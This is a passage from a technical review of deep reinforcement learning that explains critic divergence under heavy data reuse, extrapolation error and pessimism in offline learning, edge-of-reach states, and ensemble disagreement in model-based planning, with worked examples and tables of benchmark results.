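Hussing and colleagues divide the features by their length, so that the length is always 1. In the simple model, κ then equals cos θ, which can't exceed 1, and errors shrink at every refit. Real critics also change their earlier layers and train on many transitions at once, so the same result isn't guaranteed for them. But in the finger experiment, normalisation stopped the divergence completely, and the agent started to learn immediately after 100,000 early updates.

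Weight decay and dropout also reduced the divergence on this task, but not enough. Weight decay shrinks weights throughout the network, even where the data supports a high value, whereas normalisation leaves the last layer free to learn the appropriate scale for the values.

Normalising the features also worked outside this artificial test. On 15 DeepMind Control tasks, SAC with normalised features and 8 updates per step did about as well on average as SAC with resets and 32 updates per step. On difficult tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while SAC with normalised features did very well with just one update per step. Divergence can therefore make an agent fail even when it hardly reuses its data.

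Some problems remained after the values stopped exploding. Average performance fell slightly between 8 and 32 updates per step, and resetting only the policy network recovered much of the loss. On a task with a hopping robot, resets still beat normalisation until the researchers removed one of SAC's two critics. SAC normally uses the lower of the critics' two estimates to counter the overestimation that comes from choosing the highest value. On this task, the lower estimate was probably too low and discouraged the agent from exploring.

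Nauman and colleagues found a similar split. They write the critic's target with an adjustable penalty, β, on the disagreement between the two critics:

$$Q_{\text{target}}=\text{mean}-\beta\times\text{standard deviation}$$

β sets how many standard deviations to subtract from the mean of the value estimates. Estimates of 90 and 100 have a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 5, so β = 1 gives 90, the lower estimate. A cautious setting worked far better on a humanoid task, and an optimistic one worked far better on a hopper. Choosing β well could improve performance more than combining extra updates with full resets. The method adjusts β to reduce the TD error on a small share of transitions that it sets aside. Setting data aside lowers performance somewhat early on, but this effect shrinks as training continues.

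### Actions that the data doesn't contain

A critic can be badly wrong about untried actions without diverging. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured this on a task in which the simulated dog has to walk. They used TD3, another model-free method with two critics, and added normalisation that prevents the worst divergence. They held out 5% of the transitions and measured the critic's TD error in three ways:

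1. on the transitions it had trained on
2. on the held-out transitions
3. on new transitions, made by putting the simulator back into each held-out state and taking the current policy's action there

The error rose from the first to the second and again to the third. Ordinary overfitting can explain the first increase, because the training and held-out transitions come from the same source. The second increase comes from the change of action. Voelcker and colleagues call this misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from overfitting. Misgeneralisation affects training directly because the critic's targets use the values of these actions. Overestimation also grew as they raised the number of updates per step from 1 to 8 and 16.

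MAD-TD corrects the critic by replacing 5% of the real transitions in each batch with transitions generated by a learned dynamics model. Each generated transition starts from a recorded state and the current policy's action, and the model predicts the reward and the next state's internal features. This closed the gap between the held-out transitions and those with the policy's actions, and eliminated the early overestimation. On the dog tasks, performance stayed level or improved with more updates, whereas without the generated data it stagnated or fell.

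The choice of action was essential. When the model generated transitions for random actions instead, performance dropped almost to the level of the agent without generated data, so the larger dataset alone does not explain why the extra transitions helped.

MBPO, which failed on several DeepMind Control tasks, took 95% of its critic's training data from the model. With 5% generated data, the critic still learns mostly from real transitions. The model must still be reasonably good. Smaller models gave smaller gains, although even one with 64 hidden units helped.

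Resets added little to MAD-TD, whereas BRO, a strong model-free method designed for many updates per step, did not perform reliably without them. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that wrong values for untried actions are probably a major cause of failure on these tasks, and they found no sign of a primacy bias in their agent. They also found that once the values were right, extra updates had limited benefits, except on the hardest dog task. The apparent benefit of reusing data heavily may therefore depend largely on the task.

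### Poor targets from small networks

Fu and colleagues attribute the problem to the targets. They had found that larger batches can raise the validation error of small critics, which could mean either that a small network fits its targets poorly or that it produces bad targets.

To separate these, they trained a second, passive critic alongside the main one. It learned to match the main critic's targets but didn't affect those targets, the policy or the data, so they could change the size of each network independently.

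When the main critic was small, passive critics of every size had high validation error. Larger passive critics did slightly better, but their error could still rise during training. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, even passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets quite well. Enlarging the main critic reduced the error much more than enlarging the passive one, so the targets caused most of it.

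This supports their view that small critics fail here for reasons other than memorisation. According to Fu and colleagues, higher update ratios also need smaller batches, so an agent may do badly at a high ratio partly because its batch size suits a lower ratio.

### Which findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the experimental settings. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* found that values diverged in 0.9% of its experiments, but these were mainly on small problems with good coverage of states and actions. Hussing and colleagues saw divergence repeatedly when they trained robot agents with 32 or more updates per step. They suspect that coverage matters more than the amount of experience. When they trained a humanoid to run, values diverged at unpredictable times, not only near the start.

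The measurements on individual tasks also point to different failures:

| Task | TD error on training data | TD error on held-out data | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming fish, 3 or 9 updates per step | Falls with more updates | Rises with more updates | Overfitting or poor targets |
| Running humanoid, 32 updates per step | Becomes very large | Not reported | Divergence |
| Walking dog, 1 update per step | Lowest | Higher, and higher still for the policy's actions | Untried actions, with some overfitting |
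| Crawling humanoid, small critic | Falls with larger batches | Rises with larger batches | Poor targets |

The failure on the fish task is hard to explain by divergence. Li and colleagues had already normalised the features in the last layer of their critics, which is essentially the fix that Hussing and colleagues propose, and heavy data reuse still ruined the policy. The extra value given to the policy's actions also stayed about the same as performance fell, so exaggerated values for untried actions don't explain this case well either.

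The running humanoid also shows that overfitting doesn't explain every failure. Its critic failed to fit data that it had trained on many times, so memorisation can't have caused the failure. Stopping at the lowest validation error might still have limited the damage.

Most of the other findings are compatible, because one failure can lead to another. A small buffer leaves many actions untried, so the critic has to extrapolate their values. These estimates enter the targets, and repeated updates spread their errors to other states. If the errors spread weakly, the result is a moderate error that looks like overfitting, but if they spread strongly, the values diverge. More varied data would help at the first step, and resets would help at any step.

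Overfitting in the strict sense therefore contributes to the failures, but the evidence doesn't support it as the main cause in general. The clearest demonstrations of it come from small problems, where ideal early stopping helped only modestly. In the robot experiments, the strongest evidence is for divergence and for wrong values of untried actions, because learning improved when the researchers specifically corrected each of these. A passive-critic test on the swimming fish would help to show whether its critic was memorising data or fitting poor targets.

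The findings on network size are harder to reconcile. Fu and colleagues found that larger critics did better, but Feigenbaum and colleagues saw performance fall when they widened BBF's network. Both results may be right for their own conditions. Fu and colleagues used robot tasks and an architecture that its designers had already regularised for large sizes, while Feigenbaum and colleagues used images from Atari games, only 100,000 steps, and settings tuned for a smaller network.

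### High-reuse methods in 2026

The best current agents no longer collapse at update ratios that would make plain SAC fail. In *R2R2*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agents at 1, 10 and 20 updates per step on 11 simulated robot tasks. Earlier methods mostly protected the critic's output, first with many critics and later with normalisation and larger, regularised networks. Song and colleagues instead target the encoder, a network that turns each state into features for the policy and critic. The encoder learns partly by predicting the next state's features.

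They argue that heavy reuse makes the encoder overfit, and their remedy is a penalty when different features carry the same information. For features z₁ to z_d, the penalty is the average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{b=1}^{N} z_{b,i}\,z_{b,j}\right)^2$$

over all pairs of different features *i* and *j*, where *b* runs over the *N* states in a batch. A second term keeps each feature from becoming constant. Similar methods for images subtract each feature's average first. Song and colleagues leave it in, because they show that subtracting it removes information about the overall dynamics that the encoder is supposed to learn.

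At 20 updates per step, the penalty improved TD7, an agent with such an encoder, by about 22%. On the seven hardest tasks, which involve humanoids and dogs, TD7's normalised score rose from 1.02 to 1.32. After the researchers added an encoder to SimbaV2, the strongest earlier model-free method on these benchmarks, the penalty improved it further. These agents lost little or improved when the number of updates per step rose from 1 to 20. The higher returns show that the penalty works, but they don't by themselves show that it works by reducing overfitting.

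*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the critic directly by freezing each large weight matrix at its random starting values and learning only a correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a correction of rank 16 has 16,384 trainable weights instead of 262,144. The restriction lowered the critic's loss and improved the policy with several recent architectures. The paper attributes this to less overfitting, though better targets could also explain the lower loss.

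Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, treat instability as several interacting problems. One is a milder version of the feedback loop. In many Atari agents, all actions share an encoder but each has its own output. When an action earns a reward, its value also rises in the similar state that follows, so the target is likely to use the same action again. In the game Alien, which has 18 actions, the recorded action matched the critic's best next action far more often than expected by chance.

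If the two estimates rise by the same amount, κ is 1. Repeated updates on a reward of *r* then push the value towards r/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 a single reward of 1 could eventually be valued at 100. This error is large but finite, whereas the value grows without bound when κ exceeds 1/γ. Chen and colleagues also find that heavy data reuse can make a few weights grow far larger than the rest, which leaves the network less able to learn. Their agent limits both the feedback and the growth of these weights, and averages several critics. Its results on Atari 100k are competitive.

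On the same benchmark, Feigenbaum and colleagues got better results by adding weights as separate networks than by widening one network. They trained five BBF networks and averaged their value estimates, which raised the typical score from 0.84 to 0.96 of human level at two updates per step. The single wide network scored 0.72, although it had slightly more weights than the five combined. The five networks needed about eight times as much computing as one, and they still relied on periodic resets.

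Resets are less practical outside a simulator. Voelcker and colleagues point out that a real robot may be unsafe while it relearns, and that an agent must keep all its past data to recover. They compared agents by how much return they lost throughout training, not just by their final policy. MAD-TD lost less return than BRO with resets, although the two ended with similar returns.

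## What goes wrong when no new data can be collected?

Heavy data reuse, discussed in the last section, is dangerous partly because the agent makes many updates before it tries the actions its critic overrates, and an offline agent never tries them. Engineers accept this limitation where trial and error is risky or expensive, as in medicine or industrial control, and they want a policy that outperforms the controller that produced the logged data.

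Suppose a log of the half-cheetah contains only moderate torques. In one recorded transition, the robot applies a moderate torque in state *s*, earns 4.4 and reaches state s′. The log again has a moderate torque in s′, with a true value of 430. The critic rates full torque there at 500, although it would throw the robot onto its back and has a true value of 50. One TD update then goes as follows:

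1. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate in s′, which is full torque.
2. The critic supplies its estimate of 500.
3. The target becomes 4.4 + 0.99 × 500 = 499.4. With the recorded torque, it would have been 430.1.
4. Training raises the value of the recorded action in *s* towards 499.4.

The critic's value estimate for a familiar action is now also off by about 69. Updates on earlier transitions carry the error backward, and the estimate ten steps earlier is still off by about 63.

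An online agent would soon try full torque in s′ and correct the estimate of 500. The offline log has no transition that starts with full torque in s′, so training uses the estimate as a target but has no data to correct it directly.

### Learning from another agent's data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and showed how much damage it does. They used DDPG, a model-free method with a critic and a policy network that can in principle learn from any policy's data. One DDPG agent controlled the one-legged Hopper robot, and a second agent trained on the first one's data without ever acting. They tried three datasets, each with a million transitions:

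| Dataset | Source | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything the first agent did while learning, with a lot of random noise added to its actions | Unstable values and worse performance than the first agent |
| Concurrent | The first agent's replay buffer, which both agents trained on as it filled | Much worse performance than the first agent in every trial |
| Imitation | A fully trained agent | Rapidly diverging values and no successful learning |

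The concurrent test is the most informative. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions, so neither the amount nor the quality of the data can explain the gap between them. But the first agent's policy chose the actions, so when its critic overrated an action, the data included the results of trying it. The second agent's policy preferred other actions, and the data contained no results that could correct its critic's estimates of those.

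The worst failure came from the imitation dataset, even though it contained the best behaviour. An expert rarely makes mistakes, so its log has little evidence that other actions are bad. The second agent soon switched to actions that the expert never took, because its critic overestimated their value.

A larger log helps only if it also covers more actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Chenreddy and Delage (2026), gives the example of an operator who decides when to replace an ageing machine. A cautious operator always replaces it early, so even a very long log contains little data on how an old machine performs. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) likewise found that standard methods did poorly on data from a single policy. Earlier work had come close to an online agent's performance by training on that agent's entire history of 50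 million steps. Because that history was both large and drawn from many successive policies, the comparison can't show whether size or variety explains the difference.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, called BCQ, keeps the policy close to the log. A generative network proposes *n* actions similar to those recorded in similar states, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value:

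$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n} Q(s,a_i)$$

BCQ copies the logged actions when it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. It matched or beat the policy that collected the data in every test, including one with only 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time. Plain copying did best on the pure expert data.

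Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that, in a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions, a policy that uses only recorded transitions can be evaluated exactly. Each transition needs to be recorded only once, so even a small log can give correct values for such a policy.

### Three kinds of pessimism

BCQ limits which actions the policy can choose. Pessimistic methods allow any action but lower its predicted reward or value where data is thin.

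MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the log. It then trains a policy on short rollouts in these models, as MBPO does, but subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *u* is the largest spread that any of the networks predicts for the next state, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose an unfamiliar action has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty *u* of 2, while a familiar one has a reward of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The unfamiliar action has the higher penalized reward when λ = 0.1 (4.8 against 3.99), but the familiar one does when λ = 1 (3.9 against 3).

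The derivation of the simulation lemma shows how large the penalty must be to make the agent safe. For rewards between 0 and 1, an error in predicting one step changes the predicted return by at most γe/(1 − γ), where *e* is the share of probability that the model misplaces. If λu is at least this large for every state and action, a policy's real return is at least as high as its return in the penalised model.

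But with γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the penalty would have to be 0.99 per step, almost the largest possible reward. The guarantee also requires *u* to be large wherever the model is wrong, but Chua and colleagues warned that a network's predicted spread is arbitrary for inputs far from its training data.

MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues also introduced in 2020, draws a hard boundary instead. It measures the largest distance between any two networks' predictions of the next state:

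$$d(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\left\|\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\right\|$$

If the disagreement *d* between the networks exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode moves to a halt state, where the agent receives a large negative reward and can never leave. Below the threshold, MOReL uses the model's predictions without any penalty, so it assumes that the networks are right wherever they agree. An action just beyond the threshold gets the same punishment however promising it looks.

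Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a third method from 2020 by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, needs no dynamics model. It adds a term to the critic's usual TD loss:

$$L=L_{\text{TD}}+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right)$$

Both averages are over the logged data. The first is close to the critic's highest value for any action in a state, and the second is its value for the recorded action. In the half-cheetah example, these are 500 and 430, so training lowers the estimate for full torque and raises the one for moderate torque. No recorded transition constrains the estimate for full torque, so it falls easily. The effect weakens once the critic rates full torque a few points below the recorded action.

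CQL in effect treats an action missing from the log as probably worse than the recorded ones. It penalises such actions even when their results would be easy to predict.

Another common approach extends SAC's use of the lower of two critics' estimates to a larger ensemble:

$$r+\gamma\min_i Q_i(s',a')$$

Taking the lowest of several critics' estimates reverses the optimizer's curse. With ten estimates whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too low. Chenreddy and Delage point out that the method often needs many critics, and that the spread of their estimates can reflect randomness in the environment as well as lack of data.

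### What caution costs

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a drawback of pessimism with a choice between two slot machines. The log contains only plays of the first machine, which pays 1 half the time. An ensemble trained on this log was about ten times more uncertain about the second machine, so an agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never plays it.

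Suppose the agent has 100 plays, and the second machine is equally likely to pay out 90% or 10% of the time. The cautious agent earns 50 on average. Another agent tries the second machine ten times and then sticks with the better one. If it identifies the better machine correctly, it earns 90 in the good case and 46 in the bad case, or 68 on average. Ni and colleagues trained an agent that explores in this way. It did much better than the cautious agent when the unseen machine was the better of the two, and slightly worse when the known machine was better.

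Exploration works better in this example because a bad play does very little harm and the agent can adapt to what it sees after training. If a single bad action could destroy a robot, the cautious agent might be the better choice.

Too much pessimism can also lower scores on simulated robots. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, tested a method called PhyB on D4RL, the standard collection of logs for offline learning. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. For each state and action, PhyB considers *N* dynamics models, keeps the *k* that predict the lowest values, and averages those with extra weight on the lowest. Increasing *N* or reducing *k* therefore makes it more pessimistic. These are its scores on logs that combine expert and mediocre behaviour:

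| Models considered (*N*) | Models kept (*k*) | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 119.9 | 118.0 | 113.9 |
| 8 | 5 | 118.1 | 114.7 | 112.2 |
| 12 | 5 | 112.6 | 108.2 | 106.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 119.4 | 115.0 | 111.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 112.8 | 110.6 | 95.5 |

The two papers differ on which logs need more pessimism. Lin, Wang and Zheng conclude that poor data needs more pessimism than good data. But on logs of random behaviour, giving more weight to the most pessimistic models raised the half-cheetah's score by 3%, lowered the walker's by 5% and barely changed the hopper's. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, strong penalties clearly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality logs and made little difference on the mixed expert logs. Their agent can adapt during an episode, which may make unfamiliar actions less risky.

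Neither paper shows that pessimism is always harmful. On one dataset of mediocre behaviour from the hopper task, adding a pessimism penalty to Ni and colleagues' agent raised its score from 54 to 106.

### Policies that fail with a perfect model

If model error is what makes penalties necessary, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned dynamics model with the simulator itself and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. They used MOBILE, a leading method from 2023 that penalises disagreement between networks. With a perfect model there is no uncertainty, so the penalties of MOBILE, MOPO and MOReL all become zero, and the three methods reduce to the same procedure. These are the scores on nine D4RL logs:

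| Robot | Log | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah | Mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper | Medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | Mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker | Medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker | Mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker | Medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

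A "medium" log comes from a partly trained agent, and a "mixed" log is the replay buffer of such an agent. The average over all nine scores fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Two of the half-cheetah scores barely changed, but the walker scores collapsed on every log.

Sims and colleagues traced the failure to the short rollouts. In a simple example, an agent is in a corridor with positions numbered from 0, and each action moves it one position left or right or leaves it in place. Staying at position 0 earns 0.05 per step and everything else earns nothing, so with γ = 0.99 the best policy is to stay there, which has a value of 5. The log covers positions 0, 1 and 2, and each rollout starts from one of these and lasts two steps.

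In a rollout, the agent can reach position 3 after one step and then act again from there, so the critic gets training data for position 3. The agent can reach position 4 only on the last step, so position 4 appears in the data as a next state but never as a state in which the agent acts. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach.

Suppose the untrained critic gives position 4 a value of 10. Moving right from position 3 then has a target of 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and moving right from position 2 has a target of about 9.8. Even at position 0, moving right has an estimated value of about 9.6, so the agent abandons the only reward in the corridor. More rollouts don't help, because none of them contains an action taken from position 4.

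The error can also grow through the feedback loop from the previous section, because the same network estimates the values of positions 3 and 4. In an online version of MBPO, the agent would walk to position 4 in the real corridor and store what happened next. Later rollouts could start there, so the critic would get training data for position 4.

### Evidence against model error

Further results support this explanation by showing that the agent can't have found huge false rewards in the learned model. On a walker log, value estimates rose above 10¹⁰ when the learned model had no penalty. With γ = 0.99, rewards would have to be around 10⁸ per step to justify such values, but the average reward in the learned model was 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. On the two other logs that Sims and colleagues checked, the model slightly underestimated the reward.

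They also built a small environment in which a point moves around a plane, and trained an agent on ten-step rollouts with the true dynamics. The policy improved at first, then started heading for states with overestimated values, and finally ignored the reward. When they replaced the critic's estimates with the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, the agent learned successfully. This changed the values of only 0.4% of the states the agent encountered.

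The proposed remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), does not penalize model uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of critics, usually ten, and uses their lowest value estimate in each training target. The critics are not trained at edge-of-reach states, so they tend to disagree there, and the lowest estimate is much lower than the average.

When a critic trains directly on a log, the same minimum penalises any action that differs from the recorded ones. In RAVL, by contrast, the current policy chooses the actions in both the rollouts and the targets, so the actions are familiar and the penalty applies mainly to states at the edge. The policy can therefore move further from the log.

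With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine logs. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 over twelve D4RL logs, slightly below MOBILE's 80.0.

### How much model error still matters

The experiment with the true dynamics shows that edge-of-reach states are enough to ruin a policy. It doesn't show by itself that model error is harmless, because it removed the error and the penalty at the same time. RAVL's scores are a better test, because RAVL protects against edge-of-reach states with both learned models and the true dynamics. Replacing the learned models with the true dynamics removed all model error but raised RAVL's average over the nine logs only from 93.8 to 96.0.

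That is strong evidence that model error is not the main problem on this benchmark, but the rollouts lasted only one or five steps. Errors can compound far less over so few steps than over the full episodes of Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment.

The test is also artificial in that it keeps rollouts short despite using a perfect model. Researchers keep rollouts short because learned models are inaccurate. With a perfect model, they could run full episodes, and the edge-of-reach problem would disappear. In the corridor, rollouts long enough to reach the far end leave no untrained positions.

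Sims and colleagues argue that earlier penalties worked by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high at edge-of-reach states. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's critics was moderate at best, at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three logs. The same overlap means that RAVL's pessimism about values may also protect against some model errors.

Model error probably matters more when the agent learns from images. On an image-based benchmark, RAVL did better when Sims and colleagues kept the usual penalty for model uncertainty. They describe model error as a separate problem from the one RAVL addresses, and suggest combining RAVL with the penalty where both problems occur.

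Their work therefore changes the diagnosis for short rollouts in well-modelled simulators, where the critic is usually at fault rather than the dynamics model. The underlying cause is still a lack of data. With the true dynamics, the agent can generate unlimited accurate transitions, so it isn't fitting noise in a small sample. But its rollouts contain no information about the value of certain states, and the policy moves towards those whose value the critic overestimates.

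### Longer rollouts instead of penalties

Ni and colleagues use longer rollouts to make the critic's estimates at the end matter less. Repeated TD updates along a simulated rollout of *H* steps amount to the target

$$\hat r_1+\gamma \hat r_2+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}\hat r_H+\gamma^H Q$$

where *Q* is the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout. With γ = 0.99, an error of 100 in this estimate adds 95 to the target after five steps, 53 after 64 steps and less than 1 after 512 steps. The model's predicted rewards replace the rest, so this works only if the model stays accurate.

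The NEUBAY agent trains 100 dynamics models and uses one of them for each rollout. It applies no penalty and sets no fixed limit on rollout length. Instead, a rollout ends when the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold that depends on how much they disagree on the logged data. Layer normalisation keeps the models' predictions from exploding. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

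A stricter threshold should reduce model error, but it made the policies much worse:

| Disagreement that ends a rollout | Average score on 12 D4RL logs |
|---|---|
| Above the highest value on the log | 80.1 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 22.5 |

In the failed runs, the critic's values were far above the returns that the policies earned. This evidence from learned models supports the diagnosis that Sims and colleagues made using perfect ones. It also qualifies Janner and colleagues' finding that very long rollouts are harmful, because their rollouts had a fixed length even where the model was unreliable.

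NEUBAY also has a memory of the current episode, so it can adapt as the slot-machine agent did. Removing the memory lowered its average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robot tasks but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on a second benchmark, NeoRL. On these tasks, rollout length mattered much more than adaptation.

NEUBAY's results don't show that agents can generally do without pessimism. NEUBAY set a new best average on 7 of 33 logs, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. But the best pessimistic method averaged 83.6 on the D4RL robot tasks. On mazes, NEUBAY scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based alternative. It was weakest on logs of mediocre behaviour with little variety.

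Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each log by testing the policies in the real environment. They note that this is common practice, including for the methods they compared against, but a truly offline agent can't do it.

### Sampling from plausible models

Another approach keeps several dynamics models but trusts some more than others. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, introduced PSPO, which trains ten models on the log. It gives each model *T* a score *F*, the average squared difference between the critic's value and the target that the model would produce:

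$$F(T)=\text{average of }\Big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[V(s')\big]\Big)^2$$

PSPO then draws models for its rollouts with probabilities proportional to exp(−βF(T)). With β = 1, a model with a score of 0.5 is about 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 2.5. PSPO does not penalize the agent for uncertainty when it visits unfamiliar states, but it does penalize the agent's policy for departing from the one that collected the log, so it is more cautious than its description as "pessimism-free" suggests.

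On 18 D4RL logs, PSPO averaged 91.2, against 88.2 for PMDB, the best earlier method in the comparison. The reported p-value of 0.029 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Giving all ten models equal weight lowered the scores by 2% to 68%, depending on the log. Removing the penalty for departing from the original policy lowered them by 5% to 79%, so this remaining caution is important to PSPO's performance.

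The weights also differ from an ordinary Bayesian posterior, which would favour models that explain the recorded transitions well. PSPO favours models that agree with the current critic, so if the critic's values are wrong, PSPO could favour models with the same errors. The weights are often concentrated on very few models, and on the half-cheetah logs PSPO effectively used between one and two of its ten.

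PhyB, which deliberately favours pessimistic models, averaged 91.0 on the same 18 logs. The difference of 0.2 is too small to show whether sampling without an uncertainty penalty is better than moderate pessimism. PhyB scored 101.6 on another task, in which an agent sells a currency at randomly changing exchange rates. TD3+BC, a much simpler method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, scored almost as high, at 100.4.

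PSPO's extra models make it slow to train. Each training step took 112 milliseconds, compared with 81 for PMDB and 7 for TD3+BC. Once trained, PSPO no longer needs the dynamics models and chooses an action in about 3 milliseconds.

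## Can disagreement between networks show where a model is unreliable?

MOReL and NEUBAY, two of the offline methods in the last section, end a simulated episode early when several dynamics models predict different next states. Researchers also use this disagreement in online learning, planning and safety checks. It is attractive because measuring it requires no data from the places where the model is wrong. The agent only trains a few networks on the data it already has and compares their outputs.

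Suppose five networks learn how torque affects the half-cheetah's speed from a log in which the torque stays close to 0.2. All five agree at 0.2, but the data fixes the slope only roughly, so different starting weights leave them with slopes between 0.9 and 1.1. Their predictions differ by at most 0.01 at a torque of 0.25, but by up to 0.16 at full torque. Chua and colleagues showed the same pattern with networks fitted to 2,000 noisy points from a sine wave with a wide gap in the middle. The networks agreed near the points and tended to disagree far from them.

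A group of separately trained networks like this is called a deep ensemble. Its disagreement gives one-sided information about error. If *E* networks predict values f₁ to f_E with average f̄, and the true value is *y*, then

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}(f_i-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individual networks, and the last term is their disagreement. If the disagreement is large, some of the networks must be wrong, but networks that agree closely can also be wrong, because the error of their average can be any size. For example, if five networks predict speeds of 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1 and the true speed is 3, the disagreement is 0.004 and the average squared error is 4.004.

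Networks make the same mistake when they share its cause. In the torque example, all five extend a nearly straight line, so if the cheetah's feet start to slip at a torque of 0.6, every network will overestimate the speed at full torque, possibly by far more than 0.16. The networks may also all lack the same input, such as the position of a hidden obstacle, or share a flaw in training, like the MBPO networks that predicted rewards near zero on the humanoid task.

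### How PETS plans with five networks

PETS, the 2018 method of Chua and colleagues, combines an ensemble with planning. It has no policy network, and chooses each action by searching through possible futures:

1. The agent acts at random for one episode and stores the transitions.
2. It makes five new datasets by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing transitions at random from the stored ones, with repeats, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Each one contains about 63% of the distinct transitions. The agent trains one bell-curve network on each.
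3. To evaluate a sequence of actions, it places 20 simulated copies of the robot, called particles, in the current state. At every step, each particle's next state comes from a random draw from one network's bell curve.
4. The score of the sequence is the total reward, averaged over the particles.
5. The planner samples many sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones close to those, and repeats. In a test on the half-cheetah, it used five rounds of 500 sequences.
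6. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state it reaches. After each episode, it retrains the networks on all its data.

In one version, each particle stays with one network for the whole plan. The spread among particles that share a network then reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread between the networks' averages reflects epistemic uncertainty. In the other version, particles switch networks at random.

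PETS averages the networks' predicted returns and does not penalise disagreement between them. Averaging limits how much a single network's error can raise a score. If one network predicts a return of 100 for a risky action sequence and the other four predict 20, the average is 36, so the planner prefers a cautious sequence for which all five predict 40. If the mistaken network predicts 200, however, the average is 56 and the planner picks the risky sequence.

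Particles also make long plans less risky. When predictions for distant steps are unreliable, the particles scatter, and the average reward at those steps depends less on which actions the planner tries. The planner then chooses actions mostly by their predicted rewards at nearer steps. On the half-cheetah task, planners that ignored uncertainty did badly when they looked too far ahead.

Chua and colleagues compared versions of the model with and without each type of uncertainty. The ensemble with both types did best on every task except cart-pole. A single network that predicted a mean and variance came next, slightly ahead of an ensemble whose networks had no variance output. So even in a nearly deterministic simulator, disagreement was no more important than the variance output. The way of moving the particles mattered less than the choice of model. When the planner was given the half-cheetah's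 true physics, repeatedly sampling near the best action sequences did much better than the purely random sampling that Nagabandi and colleagues had used, so part of PETS's advantage over their agent probably came from better search.

The eightfold saving in data on the half-cheetah was relative to SAC's performance in 2018. The result was important at the time because earlier model-based agents with neural networks had learned fast but ended up with worse policies. Its learning curves show the best reward each run had reached so far, averaged over ten runs, so they cannot show any later decline.

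### When an ensemble is worth its cost

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, separated the effect of the ensemble from that of other design choices. They recorded 500 episodes per task from a model-free agent at five stages of its training, so the data ranged from random to expert behaviour. They tuned a planner on the true physics and used it unchanged with every learned model.

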